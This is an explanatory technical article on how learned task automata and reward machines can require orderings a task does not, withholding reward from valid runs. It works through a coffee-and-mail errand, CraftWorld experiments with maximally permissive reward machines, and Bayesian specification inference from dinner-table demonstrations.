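# Learned task automata that withhold reward from valid orderings

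## How a task automaton pays reward, and when it is too narrow

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that tracks an agent's progress through a task and gives a reward when the agent completes it. Researchers use these machines for multi-step tasks in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A common example is an errand in which the agent must collect coffee and mail, in either order, and then go to the office. An engineer can write the automaton by hand, which is slow and error-prone, or use software to infer it from a few successful runs. A typical fault of inferred automata is that they require the order in which steps happened to occur in those runs, even though the task does not, and so give no reward for other orders that would work equally well.

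Suppose the software has a single recording of the errand, in which the demonstrator picked up coffee (c), then mail (m), then walked to the office (o). The software builds a chain of states from that recording. The first state leads to the second on c, the second to the third on m, and the third to the finish on o, where the machine gives a reward of 1. The chain requires coffee before mail, even though the errand allows either order.

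### Events, traces and machine states

An event is a high-level fact that the agent can detect, such as "coffee picked up". The agent detects events through a labelling function, which maps each step it takes to the set of events that hold at that step. The sequence of events over one episode or demonstration is a trace. In the office gridworld from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), an event occurs when the agent steps onto a marked square, so the agent fetches coffee just by walking onto the coffee square. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a four-move walk on a 12-by-9 version of the grid. The walk passes the coffee machine (c) and ends at the office (o), so its trace is c, o after steps with no events are removed.

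A deterministic finite automaton reads a trace one event at a time. It has a finite set of states Q, an initial state, a set F ⊆ Q of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state δ(q, e) for each state q and event e. It accepts a trace if the last event leaves it in F. A task automaton is a deterministic finite automaton whose acceptance of a trace should mean that the agent has completed the task. A reward machine is a task automaton whose transitions also output reward. Parac and colleagues use a version with one accepting state, for success, and one rejecting state, for irreversible failure. If the only reward is 1 on acceptance, the machine is equivalent to the set of traces it accepts. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) treat a task specification as such a set, with a reward of 1 for traces in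 the set and 0 for all others.

The agent needs to know the machine's state as well as its own position. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward for a step depends only on the current situation and action. The errand breaks that assumption because stepping into the same office square should give a reward of 1 after both pick-ups and 0 before them. The usual fix is to learn over pairs (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the machine. Rewards then depend only on the current pair and action, so ordinary algorithms work again. Q-learning, for instance, estimates the long-run value q(s, u, a) of each action a in each pair. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken toward r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), where r is the reward just received, γ discounts later reward, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. On a 12-by-9 grid,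 the chain's three unfinished states make 324 pairs.

The r in that formula comes from the machine, so the machine sets the standard for what the agent learns. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* that a policy that is optimal for the machine need not be optimal for the task if the machine requires one order where another is quicker.

### The chain on a mail-first errand

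If the agent now picks up the mail first and produces the valid trace m, c, o, its reward depends on an easily overlooked convention for handling events for which the current state has no listed transition.

Under the lenient convention, an unlisted event leaves the state unchanged. Call the chain's unfinished states u₀, u₁ and u₂. On the trace m, c, o, the machine stays in u₀ on m, moves to u₁ on c, and stays in u₁ on o, because only m leads out of u₁. The agent has done everything the errand requires and has earned 0. It can still earn 1, but it must fetch the mail a second time, as in the trace m, c, m, o, which passes through u₁ and u₂. This is possible because the mail event recurs whenever the agent steps onto the mail square.

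Under the strict convention, an unlisted event sends the machine to a rejecting state it can't leave. A mail-first errand enters that state at its opening m, so no continuation of it earns reward.

| Trace | True errand | Chain, lenient | Chain, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, m, o | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| m, c, o | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| m, c, m, o | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c, o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both conventions are in ordinary use. Toro Icarte and colleagues have ten tasks in which the agent must touch coloured balls in sequence. Eight of them tolerate contact with other colours, and the other two end in failure as soon as the agent touches a ball out of turn. Their machine for coffee and mail has four unfinished states: the agent has nothing, coffee only, mail only, or both. Two routes lead from the first state to the last, so an agent that starts near the mail can collect it first.

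### Too narrow, too broad, or both

The comparison in the table extends to any learned task automaton. Let T be the set of traces that complete the true task and L the set that the learned automaton accepts. The automaton is under-generalised if T contains traces that L lacks, and over-generalised if L contains traces that T lacks. The chain is purely under-generalised, because every trace it accepts has coffee and mail before the office, but it rejects the valid trace m, c, o. A machine that rewarded any c followed by o, regardless of mail, would be purely over-generalised, because it would accept every valid trace as well as the incomplete c, o.

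The same automaton can reward an incomplete task and withhold reward from a valid ordering. Merging u₁ and u₂ in the strict chain, as learning algorithms that generalise by merging states might do, produces a state that loops on m and leads to the finish on o. The automaton now rewards c, o, although nobody fetched the mail, and still rejects m, c, o at the first event. Loosening an automaton in one place therefore does not necessarily stop it from being too narrow in another, so a designer who sees it accept invalid sequences cannot conclude that it accepts all the valid ones.

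Precision and recall measure the two errors separately. Precision is the share of accepted traces that are valid, and recall is the share of valid traces that the automaton accepts. Both can change with trace length. Among traces of three events, two complete the errand and the lenient chain accepts one, so its recall is 1/2. Among traces of four events, sixteen have both pick-ups before some visit to the office and the chain accepts nine, so its recall rises to 9/16. It rises because the extra event sometimes supplies the repeated trip for mail.

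*Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality* (2022) uses the same two ratios, precision and recall, to compare models inferred from traces with known reference models. One inferred model had a precision of 1 at every trace length, so it accepted no invalid traces, but its recall settled at 30 per cent, so it eventually missed 70 per cent of the valid ones. The paper still rates it as exceptionally accurate. For another model, both ratios fell toward zero as the traces grew longer, so it was both too narrow and too broad.

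A chain leaves out more valid orders when the task allows more freedom. Suppose a task requires n events, once each and in any order, followed by a fixed final step. There are n! valid orders, and a chain accepts one. It accepts 1 of 2 for coffee and mail, 1 of 6 for three free events, and 1 of 120 for five.

Most tasks fix some orders and leave others free. A precedence constraint is a rule that one event must come before another, and a partial order is a set of such constraints that leaves some pairs of events unconstrained. The valid orderings are the partial order's linearisations, the complete sequences that respect every constraint. One genuine constraint among the five free events would cut the valid orders from 120 to 60, but a chain would still accept only one. The errand's partial order has two constraints, c before o and m before o. The chain adds a third, c before m. A constraint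 like this, which is in the learned specification but not in the task, is an extra order.

### What successful demonstrations leave open

The chain is a defensible inference, because the trace c, m, o fits at least two errands. In one, the pick-ups can happen in either order, and the demonstrator happened to pass the coffee machine first. In the other, the staff want the mail collected after the coffee, to catch a late delivery, so m, c, o counts as a failure. An order that is missing from the data may be forbidden or merely undemonstrated, and successful demonstrations alone are not enough to tell which.

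More recordings help only if the learner assumes something about how the demonstrator chooses between valid orders. If people chose by tossing a coin, ten coffee-first runs in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024, and a learner could reasonably conclude that the order matters. But a demonstrator who always takes the shorter walk would produce the same ten runs even if the task allowed either order.

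Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, describe learning from observed successes alone, called positive examples, as ill-posed, because a one-state automaton that accepts every trace classifies all the examples correctly. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, describe both this automaton and the opposite extreme, one that accepts only the observed traces. One such automaton is a prefix tree, which has one state for each observed beginning of a trace. For a single recording of the errand, the prefix tree is the strict chain. The same problem arises in temporal logic, which states task rules as formulas over time. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) notes that if a demonstration only has to satisfy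 the unknown formula, every formula it satisfies remains a candidate, including those that are always true.

Choosing between the extremes requires a criterion beyond the data. Roy and colleagues cap the number of states and search for an automaton that accepts all the examples and whose accepted set cannot shrink further under that cap. Their algorithm starts from the accept-everything automaton and repeatedly uses a logic solver to look for one that accepts strictly less, until the solver finds none. On the trace c, m, o, a cap of one state returns the automaton that accepts everything. A cap of five allows the chain's four states and a failure state, and the search returns an automaton that accepts only c, m, o. The example is the same in both runs, so the cap alone determines whether m, c, o is accepted.

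Even with an unlimited supply of successes, no learner can in general be guaranteed to arrive at the right automaton from positive examples alone, according to a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold that both papers cite. A learner can widen a guess that is too narrow if a valid trace outside it turns up later, but no further success can expose a guess that is too broad, because every valid trace already fits it. This gives designers a good reason to prefer narrow guesses, though with only a handful of demonstrations, the trace that would have widened the guess may never appear.

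One solution is to demonstrate every order. In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) infer reward machines from video of a simulated robot arm moving blocks. Each machine contains only the transitions that appear in the demonstrations. Stacking three blocks in a fixed order took one demonstration. Placing two blocks at separate spots took two, and placing three took six, one for each order. The inferred machines were correct, but an algorithmic expert supplied the demonstrations and deliberately covered the variations. A person showing a robot a household task is unlikely to demonstrate every order.

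Recording failures as well as successes would help, since a failed run of m, c, o would show that the order matters. Bordais and Neider note that such examples can be hard to obtain, or unrealistic to gather, as with self-driving cars.

### Learners that also receive the true reward

Some learners have more than demonstrations to work with, because the agent acts in an environment that already gives the true reward, and the software infers a machine that explains those rewards. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), for example, describes a learner that uses traces recording the observations, actions and reward at every step. A learner of this kind can rule out the chain from the mail-first errand, m, c, o, because the environment gives a reward of 1 and the chain predicts 0.

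*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents an algorithm that trains an agent with a hypothesis machine, the smallest one that reproduces every reward in a store of counterexamples. When a trace earns something other than what the hypothesis predicts, the algorithm adds the trace to the store and infers a new machine. The revisions must stop eventually. The true machine always fits the store, so the hypothesis is never larger than the true machine. There are finitely many machines up to that size, and the algorithm never returns to one that a counterexample has ruled out.

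The same check works against over-generalisation. If the store held only c, m, o with rewards 0, 0 and 1, the smallest machine that fits would have one state and give reward for every visit to the office. The agent would refute it the first time it arrived empty-handed and received no reward. But the check covers only the sequences the agent tries. An agent trained on the lenient chain collects 1 for c, m, o and has little incentive to walk into the office after m, c, so it won't find the contradiction unless it happens to try that order while exploring.

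Between these two groups are learners that see detailed behaviour but no reward. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) assumes access to an expert's action probabilities after every possible history of events up to some length. This is far more informative than a few successes because it includes what the expert would do after picking up the mail first. The expert would go back for the mail only if it were following the chain rather than the true errand. Even so, the method can recover the machine only up to policy equivalence, which treats two machines as the same if they induce the same behaviour in the given environment. If the only path to the mail crosses the coffee square, no history begins with m, so the chain and the two-route machine are indistinguishable. The same limit applies in *Active Reward Machine Inference From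 Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), where the learner must also work out the events.

When only demonstrations are available, there is no external reward to contradict the chain. The chain outputs 0 for m, c, o, and the agent trains on that 0 as if it were the errand's true reward.

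## What a single fixed order costs an agent: reward machines in CraftWorld

An agent that trains on the chain can still learn to run the errand, though perhaps by a poor route. Varricchione and colleagues measured how much agents lose this way in CraftWorld, a simplified grid version of the video game Minecraft, where an agent gathers materials and makes things from them. They trained agents on reward machines that accepted one, some or all of the valid ways to complete a task.

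These machines came from plans that software computed from a description of the task, not from traces. The study therefore isolates the effect of a narrow machine without examining what makes it narrow. Every machine rewards only sequences that complete the task, so none of the harm can come from reward for unfinished work.

### Two bridges and three machines

The simplest task is to build a bridge. For an iron bridge, the agent gathers wood and iron and takes them to a factory. For a rope bridge, it gathers wood and grass and takes them to a toolshed. It can pick up the two materials in either order, so there are four valid orders, two for each bridge.

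The planning software starts from a list of actions, each with its requirements and effects. For example, using the factory requires wood and iron, consumes both and produces a bridge. The software can compute a sequential plan, which puts the actions in one fixed order, or a partial-order plan, which orders them only where necessary. To build a partial-order plan, it works backwards from the goal. When an action has an unmet requirement, the software adds an earlier action to meet it. It adds further ordering constraints only where another action would undo the requirement before it is needed. Collecting wood and collecting iron don't depend on each other, so the partial-order plan leaves their order open.

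A machine built from a sequential plan is a chain like the one for the errand, and might accept only wood, grass, toolshed. A machine built from one partial-order plan accepts both orders for one kind of bridge, but no order for the other kind. Varricchione and colleagues introduced the maximally permissive reward machine, which is built from all the partial-order plans for the task. Each of its states represents a history of progress, and it moves forward whenever the next event continues at least one valid plan. All three machines follow the lenient convention.

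| Machine for the bridge task | Valid orders accepted, out of four | Unfinished states |
|---|---|---|
| One sequential plan | 1 | 3 |
| One partial-order plan | 2 | 4 |
| All partial-order plans | 4 | 8 |

One partial-order plan would be enough for the coffee-and-mail errand, because there is only one set of things to collect. The bridge task also has a choice of materials, and reordering the steps of a plan for an iron bridge doesn't produce a plan for a rope one.

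### Why accepting more orders cannot lower the best result

Varricchione and colleagues prove that, from every starting state, the best policy under the permissive machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any single partial-order plan. That policy is in turn at least as good as the best one under a machine built from a sequential plan. If ρ* is the optimal policy under each machine, then

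ρ*(all plans) ≥ ρ*(one partial-order plan) ≥ ρ*(one sequential plan).

The first inequality holds because the permissive machine rewards every run that the partial-order machine rewards, and others besides. Any policy that an agent can learn from the partial-order machine is therefore also available with the permissive machine, so the best policy available with the permissive machine is at least as good. The same argument gives the second inequality, but only when the sequential plan is one of the orderings of the partial-order plan. Otherwise, an agent that starts beside grass may do better with a sequential plan for a rope bridge than with a partial-order plan for an iron one.

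The theorem allows ties. If getting coffee first gives the shortest route from every possible starting point, the chain does not hurt the agent's performance once training has finished.

A further theorem gives the condition under which the best policy for the permissive machine completes the task in the fewest possible actions. The planning description must be adequate for the goal, meaning that it can express the goal and that some shortest solution in the real environment passes through all the events of one of the plans, in an order that the plan allows. A description that left out grass would fail this condition wherever the rope bridge was quicker, and a machine built from "all plans" would still be too narrow.

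The guarantee also depends on the description including every requirement. Suppose an engineer forgets to specify that the final delivery requires mail. The software will then find the plan c, o, and the permissive machine will reward an errand with no mail. Neither theorem rules this out, because both assume the description's requirements are correct.

### 250 agents on thirty maps

The experiments covered three tasks. In the first, the agent builds a bridge. In the second, it builds a bridge and uses it to reach gold. In the third, it can collect either gold or a gem, and the gem requires an axe, which the agent makes from iron and a wooden stick. The first two tasks each have two partial-order plans and four sequential plans. The third has three partial-order plans and seven sequential plans.

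For each task, Varricchione and colleagues generated ten maps of 41 by 41 squares. On every map they trained one agent with the permissive machine and one with each single-plan machine, which comes to 250 agents. Each agent trained by Q-learning for 10 million steps, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and took a random action a tenth of the time. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers tested it on the same map from five fixed starting points. The agent lost one point per step until it finished, so a higher score meant a faster solution.

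The permissive machine produced the highest rewards in all three tasks, followed by partial-order machines and then sequential machines, as the theorem suggests. The size of the gaps is harder to interpret, because the researchers chose maps and starting points where the quickest plan depended on where the agent began. On the first bridge map, for instance, an iron bridge was quicker from the upper half and a rope bridge from the lower half. If one plan had always been quickest, the machine for that plan would eventually have matched the permissive one.

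Alechina and Logan's *Lecture 2* reproduces a standard list of ten CraftWorld tasks, six of which have two or three valid orders. A chain accepts only one order, so it would reject half or two-thirds of the valid orders for each of those six tasks.

The published curves also pool all the single-plan agents of each kind, so they compare the permissive machine with a typical plan rather than the best plan for the map. One illustrated run of the gold-or-gem task does compare the machine with the best plan. The gem was the best target from the chosen starting point.

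| Machine | Result |
|---|---|
| All partial-order plans | Gem in 60 steps |
| Plan for the gem | Gem in 60 steps |
| Plan for gold by rope bridge | Gold in 63 steps |
| Plan for gold by iron bridge | Not completed after 10 million training steps |

The permissive machine tied with the best single plan, but it didn't require anyone to know in advance that the gem was the better target from that square. The rope-bridge plan took only three more steps, or 5 per cent, which many designers would accept.

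The iron-bridge agent's failure is more serious, and the theorem does not predict it. The theorem compares the best policies that exist under each machine, and a slow route to the gold by iron bridge presumably existed. The agent probably never learned that route. Varricchione and colleagues treat the failure as an example of the problems with training on a single plan, but they do not trace its cause.

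### Longer routes, failed starts and good work marked as failure

The extra three steps and the failed run are different harms, and the CraftWorld scores do not measure a third. A small version of the errand shows all three. A corridor has nine squares, numbered 0 to 8. The coffee machine is on square 0 and the mail is on square 6. The office is one step off the corridor, through a door at square 3. The learned chain requires coffee before mail.

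The fixed order adds no steps for an agent that starts on square 1. The agent takes one step to the coffee, six to the mail and four to the office, and no valid route is shorter than these 11 steps. From square 8, the shortest route collects the mail on the way to the coffee and takes 12 steps. Under the lenient convention, the chain does not count that first visit to the mail, so the agent has to walk to the coffee, return for the mail and then go to the office. It still completes the errand, but in 18 steps, 50% more than necessary.

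Under the strict convention, the agent on square 8 cannot succeed. It has to cross the mail square to reach the coffee, and crossing it sends the machine to its rejecting state, so training has nothing to reinforce. An agent that starts on square 1 still scores perfectly, so a designer who tests only from there will miss the fault and may not discover it until the agent starts elsewhere or somebody rearranges the office.

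The remaining harm can occur even if no agent is trained on the chain. Suppose an agent that learned the errand some other way starts on square 8 and follows the ideal 12-step route. The chain gives it 0, the same score as an agent that never moved. People who use a task automaton to grade or monitor agents may therefore reject a good agent or "correct" behaviour that was right. In CraftWorld, a chain for wood, iron, factory would advance when the agent picked up wood, then stay in that state while the agent correctly completed a rope bridge. The experiments compare agents trained on different machines, so they do not measure how often a narrow machine would misjudge a competent agent trained another way.

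A designer can find detours by comparing the agent's routes with the shortest valid route, and can test the agent from many starting points to see where it fails. To check whether the machine marks valid work as failure, the designer needs valid runs from a source other than the agent trained on it, because that agent has learned to avoid the orders the machine rejects.

### The price in learning speed

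In all three tasks, however, agents with the permissive machine converged more slowly than agents with single-plan machines, and the delay was greatest in the gold-or-gem task. In a short summary of the study, Varricchione and colleagues suggest that an agent with more ways to finish also has to explore more before it finds a good one.

The agent also has the fewest values to learn with a chain and the most with the permissive machine. If the environment state is just the agent's position, a 41-by-41 map has 1,681 environment states. Pairing these with the unfinished machine states for the bridge task gives 5,043 pairs for a chain, 6,724 for a partial-order machine and 13,448 for the permissive machine.

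Part of that growth comes from the permissive machine keeping "wood, then iron" and "iron, then wood" as separate states, although the agent has the same materials and the same remaining work in both. Merging such pairs would cut the number of unfinished states from eight to six, and the machine would still accept all four orders. The difference grows quickly with longer tasks. With five free events before a fixed final step, a chain has 6 unfinished states, a machine that tracks only which events have happened has 32, and a machine that also tracks their order has 326. Only the two larger machines accept all 120 orders.

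Earlier work had found that a fixed order can help an agent learn quickly. Illanes, Yan and colleagues, in *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents pre-trained skills, such as fetching coffee, so that they mainly had to learn which skill to use next. An agent that followed a single sequential plan soon stopped improving, but some of the more flexible agents needed up to ten times as much training to match it. The agent that chose freely among the skills a partial-order plan allowed at each point learned quickly and achieved the best final results.

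The advantage of partial-order plans was less consistent in later experiments. In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020) proved a ranking much like the CraftWorld theorem, in which fewer restrictions allow a better optimal policy. In the last of their office tasks, an agent guided by a partial-order plan needed 70,000 training steps to settle on routes about 10 steps longer than the optimum. An agent with the same skills and no plan needed at least 1.8 million training steps to do as well, though it eventually came within 5 steps of the optimum. Plain Q-learning found the optimum after 3.85 million training steps.

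In their Minecraft-like world, however, the sequential plan gave reasonable results after very little training, while the partial-order plan did no better than no plan. The planning description did not fully match that world. An agent carrying wood could walk across a tool bench and accidentally turn the wood into a plank, which undid earlier progress. When the researchers added a check on whether the current plan was still valid, the partial-order agent improved significantly but still did not reach high-quality policies. A looser order allows a better policy, but an agent may not find it with limited training.

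More recent work suggests that the effect of fixing the order also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026) compared a machine that required mail before coffee with the two-route machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues on the coffee-and-mail errand. The agent with the fixed order reached the optimal reward per step sooner with ordinary Q-learning, but the two-route machine led to faster learning with a method that learns from counterfactual experiences.

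Alechina and Logan explain that, after each real step, the algorithm in that method computes what the machine would have done from each of its states and updates the value estimates for all of them. When an agent with nothing in hand steps onto the coffee square, for example, the algorithm also updates its estimate for an agent that arrives there with the mail. Each step yields four experiences with the two-route machine and three with the fixed-order machine. Varricchione and colleagues believe that this difference explains the reversal. They tested one errand on one map, so the result may not hold for larger tasks. Still, the CraftWorld experiments used ordinary Q-learning, so they may overstate the slowdown for a designer who uses counterfactual experiences.

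### Fixing an order on purpose

A designer with a small training budget might deliberately require one order. This is reasonable if every run starts from the same place and the designer knows the shortest order from there. The chain then rules out only longer routes, and the agent has less to learn.

Trapasso and Jonsson (2025), in *Concurrent Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, make a similar choice for teams of agents. Their software computes a partial-order plan, flattens it into a single sequence and gives each agent a chain containing its part. Two agents learned a near-optimal policy for one office task in 600 training steps, against 21,000 for a central learner that controlled both. The method also handled teams of ten. Most of the gain probably comes from splitting the problem between agents. The experiments include no version that leaves the order free, so they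 do not show how much the flattening helped or hurt. Trapasso and Jonsson leave non-linear machines and sets of diverse plans to future work, and expect that diverse plans might produce better machines.

Someone who learns an automaton from a few traces is in a weaker position than either of these designers. At best, the learned order suits the place where the demonstrator started. Faster training justifies keeping that order only if someone has checked it against the other starting points.

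A designer can also speed up learning without withholding reward, by steering early exploration towards coffee-first runs while the machine still rewards both orders. Q-learning can learn about one policy while the agent follows another, so the early preference need not limit the final policy, as long as the agent keeps trying other orders.

Splitting a task into parts avoids having to list its orders. *RM-VLM* (2026) includes a prompt for generating reward machines from a plain-language task description. The prompt instructs the model to write a separate machine for each independent sub-goal, and to put stages in the same machine only when one must follow another or a constraint must hold throughout. Software then combines the machines. For the errand, one machine could require coffee and then the office, and another mail and then the office. If the combined machine gives reward once both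 have finished, it accepts c, m, o and m, c, o, and rejects c, o. But the split must preserve the task's real constraints. With three separate machines for coffee, mail and office, the combined machine would also accept o, c, m, and reward an agent that visited the office first and never brought anything back.

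## Fork before spoon: an extra rule inferred from 71 table settings

In CraftWorld, the task description settled which orders mattered. Software that learns from demonstrations has no such description, so any order in its data could be a rule or a coincidence. Bayesian specification inference assigns probabilities to the two possibilities. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, and *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) extended it to learn from failures as well as successes. One test of the method used 71 recordings of people setting a dinner table. From these, one version of the method inferred that the fork must go down before the spoon, which the task did not require.

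The method gives every candidate set of rules a prior probability before any data arrive. It multiplies this by a likelihood, which scores how well the candidate accounts for the demonstrations. It then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities, and takes the candidate with the highest one as the best estimate.

### Three kinds of clause

Each candidate is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. Shah and colleagues keep the search manageable by allowing only formulas that join three kinds of clause with "and".

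| Kind of clause | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition that always holds | G τ | The demonstrator's wrists stay clear of the centrepiece |
| Subtask to complete | π_w → F ω_w | If the menu calls for a spoon, the spoon ends up in its place |
| Precedence constraint | π_v → (¬ω_w U ω_v) | If the menu calls for a plate, the bowl stays off until the plate is down |

Here ω_w becomes true when subtask w is complete, and π_w is true if the occasion calls for w. An engineer supplies these events and conditions, and the software selects which clauses to include.

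A formula becomes an automaton if each state stands for the part of the formula that still has to come true. With the extra order, the errand's two pick-ups are written F c ∧ F m ∧ (¬m U c). After c, only F m remains, and once m follows, nothing remains and the automaton accepts. If m comes first, the last clause is false and no later event can make it true. An extra order in this form therefore works like the strict convention, under which a second trip for the mail doesn't help.

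### Three priors over orders

The precedence constraints come from a graph of the subtasks, with one clause for every pair in which one subtask leads to the other, directly or through other subtasks. Shah and colleagues tried three priors, each building the graph differently.

The single-chain prior picks one complete sequence at random. It can't leave any pair free, so it suits only tasks with a fixed order.

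The sets-of-chains prior shuffles the subtasks and then cuts the sequence into pieces, with a 0.3 chance of a cut after each subtask. Order matters within a piece but not between pieces.

The forest prior adds subtasks one at a time. Each subtask either starts a new tree or joins an existing one, and if it joins one, the same choice repeats among the subtasks below that tree's root. The chance of joining a tree is proportional to its size, and the chance of starting a new one is proportional to a constant that Shah and colleagues set to 5. A subtask must come before everything below it in its tree, but subtasks on separate branches can be done in any order relative to each other. A forest can express "plate first, then bowl and glass in either order", which a set of chains cannot.

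All three priors give zero probability to the right formula for the coffee-and-mail errand, although the template allows it. The office has to come after both coffee and mail, but in a tree all the predecessors of a subtask lie on a single path, so coffee and mail would need a fixed order too. If every run gets coffee first, the software can infer the chain coffee, mail, office. If the data contain both orders, the chain no longer fits, and the best remaining candidates omit a real constraint. One of them requires coffee before the office but accepts coffee, office, mail, where the mail comes too late.

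Shah and colleagues describe the forest prior as biased towards longer chains, and they found more extra orders with it. Under the published settings, however, it imposes fewer orders than the sets-of-chains prior. With two subtasks, the forest prior imposes an order 17 per cent of the time and the sets-of-chains prior 70 per cent. With eight, the averages are about 3 and about 11 ordered pairs out of 28. The extra orders therefore more likely come from the likelihood, which can reward more combinations of accidental orders when branching is possible, or from the search.

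### Doubling the score for every clause

Shah and colleagues compared two likelihoods. The complexity-based likelihood assigns a demonstration that satisfies a formula with N clauses a score proportional to 2^N, so each added clause doubles the score of every demonstration that still satisfies the formula. A demonstration that violates the formula gets a score set by a penalty, ε. The complexity-independent likelihood assigns 1 − ε to a demonstration that satisfies the formula and ε to one that doesn't, however many clauses the formula has.

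The doubling follows the size principle, which holds that when data fit two hypotheses, the more restrictive one makes them more probable. If a demonstrator may pick up coffee and mail in either order and chooses at random, a coffee-first run has a probability of 1/2. If the task requires coffee first, the probability is 1, so the doubling is exactly right for a demonstrator who chooses at random when either order is allowed.

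A few demonstrations can outweigh a prior. For these two pick-ups, the forest prior favours leaving the order free over requiring coffee first by 10 to 1. Four coffee-first runs multiply the odds for requiring coffee first by 16, which makes it the better candidate. The sets-of-chains prior favours requiring coffee first by 7 to 6 even before any demonstrations.

For longer sequences, doubling the score for each clause raises it too much, because the clauses overlap. A chain of eight subtasks has 28 precedence clauses, which multiply the score by about 268 million. But the chain allows only one of 40,320 possible orders, so the size principle would justify a factor of only 40,320. The method counts "plate before bowl" as separate evidence even though it follows from "plate before small plate" and "small plate before bowl".

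The doubling also assumes that behaviour without the rule would satisfy it half the time. Shah and colleagues note that under this assumption, and with a nearly perfect demonstrator, their score matches the earlier estimator of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. If the coffee machine stands by the door, coffee-first runs are common with or without a rule, so they are much weaker evidence for one. A later method, Demonstration Informed Specification Search, accounts for the effort the alternative routes would take.

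The complexity-independent likelihood avoids this push towards extra orders but errs towards formulas that require too little. It gives the same score to every formula that fits all the demonstrations, so only the prior distinguishes them. For example, the run c, m, o satisfies the full errand but also a formula that requires only coffee. In a test with a fixed true order, this likelihood gave high posterior probability to simple, uninformative formulas, while the complexity-based one came closer to the complete specification. Shah and colleagues concluded that the size principle was key to learning from successes alone.

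### Waypoints with a known order

Shah and colleagues tested the priors against known rules by programming a simulated agent to visit waypoints while avoiding threats, whose positions changed with every demonstration. They compared the sets-of-chains and forest priors using the complexity-based likelihood.

| True order | Sets of chains | Forests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 1, 2, 3, 4 | Exact rules with the larger training sets | More correct orders from few demonstrations, but not all of them even after 30 |
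| Partial: 1, 3, 5 in order, 2 and 4 free | Truth among the top five candidates from 10 demonstrations | The same |
| Free: five waypoints in any order | Truth ranked first from 10 demonstrations | The same, with more extra orders among the other candidates |

Ten demonstrations is a plausible number for the free task. If the agent visited the five waypoints in random order, each of the ten pairs would have a 1 in 512 chance of appearing in the same order in all ten demonstrations, and the chance of this happening to at least one pair would be about 2 per cent. With three demonstrations, the chance for each pair is 1 in 4, so on average two or three pairs would seem to have a required order. People who want to give only a few demonstrations need a different approach, such as TaPeR, which works with two to seven.

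The simulated agent had no habits, however. People do, and a habit survives any number of demonstrations.

### The dinner table

Six participants set the table with up to eight pieces: a knife, fork and spoon, two plates of different sizes, a bowl, a mug and a water glass. Each of the four menus called for its own selection of pieces. Motion-capture cameras tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true rules were to place every piece the menu called for, keep clear of the centrepiece, and put down the large plate, then the small plate, then the bowl. That order was physically necessary on some menus because the three pieces formed a stack.

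With sets of chains, the true formula was always among the top five candidates. With forests, the inferred formulas contained extra ordering rules. One of these, fork before spoon, remained even with all 71 demonstrations, only four of which violated it.

Whether four violations should have been enough to exclude the rule depends on the penalty. The published setting is

ε = 4 × log 2 × (|T| + |Ω| + ½|Ω|(|Ω| − 1)),

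where |T| is the number of conditions that might always have to hold and |Ω| is the number of subtasks. For one centrepiece and eight pieces, the bracket comes to 37 and ε to about 103. Shah and colleagues explain that they chose it so that one violation would cancel the contribution of four satisfying demonstrations.

The true formula has 12 clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the stack. If all 71 demonstrations satisfy it, the 67 that also satisfy "fork before spoon" multiply the odds of the formula with that extra clause, relative to the true formula, by 2^67. The four violations reduce these odds by a factor that depends on how ε is interpreted.

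| Reading of the penalty | Effect of each violation on the odds | Result for "fork before spoon" |
|---|---|---|
| ε is the score itself, in place of 2^12 | Divides by 40 | About 2^46 to 1 in favour |
| One violation cancels four doublings of this clause | Divides by 16 | 2^51 to 1 in favour |
| ε is a penalty on a logarithmic scale | Divides by 2^160 | 2^573 to 1 against |

If ε is the score itself, a six-clause formula would absurdly give 64 to a demonstration that satisfies it and 103 to one that breaks it. The logarithmic reading makes more sense of the published equation. A demonstration that satisfies all 37 possible clauses has a log score of 37 × log 2, and four such scores add up to exactly ε. On this reading, the arithmetic alone excludes the rule, and a single violation would have been enough to do so.

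Both priors disfavor the extra clause, by 10 to 1 for forests and 18 to 7 for sets of chains, but both effects are tiny compared with that of the likelihood. An exact calculation would therefore rank these two formulas the same way under either prior. If the true formula really ranked first with sets of chains, the search went wrong in at least one of the two cases.

The search is approximate. It proposes a formula and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of its posterior score to that of the current formula. The share of samples spent at each formula then estimates its posterior probability. Shah and colleagues drew 10,000 samples. Eight pieces can form 394,353 sets of chains but 4,782,969 forests, so the samples could cover at most 0.2 per cent of the forests. The search may have reached a good formula with the extra rule and never found the better one without it. Repeated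 runs would help to test this explanation. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer of *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* objected that the experiments showed only a single run.

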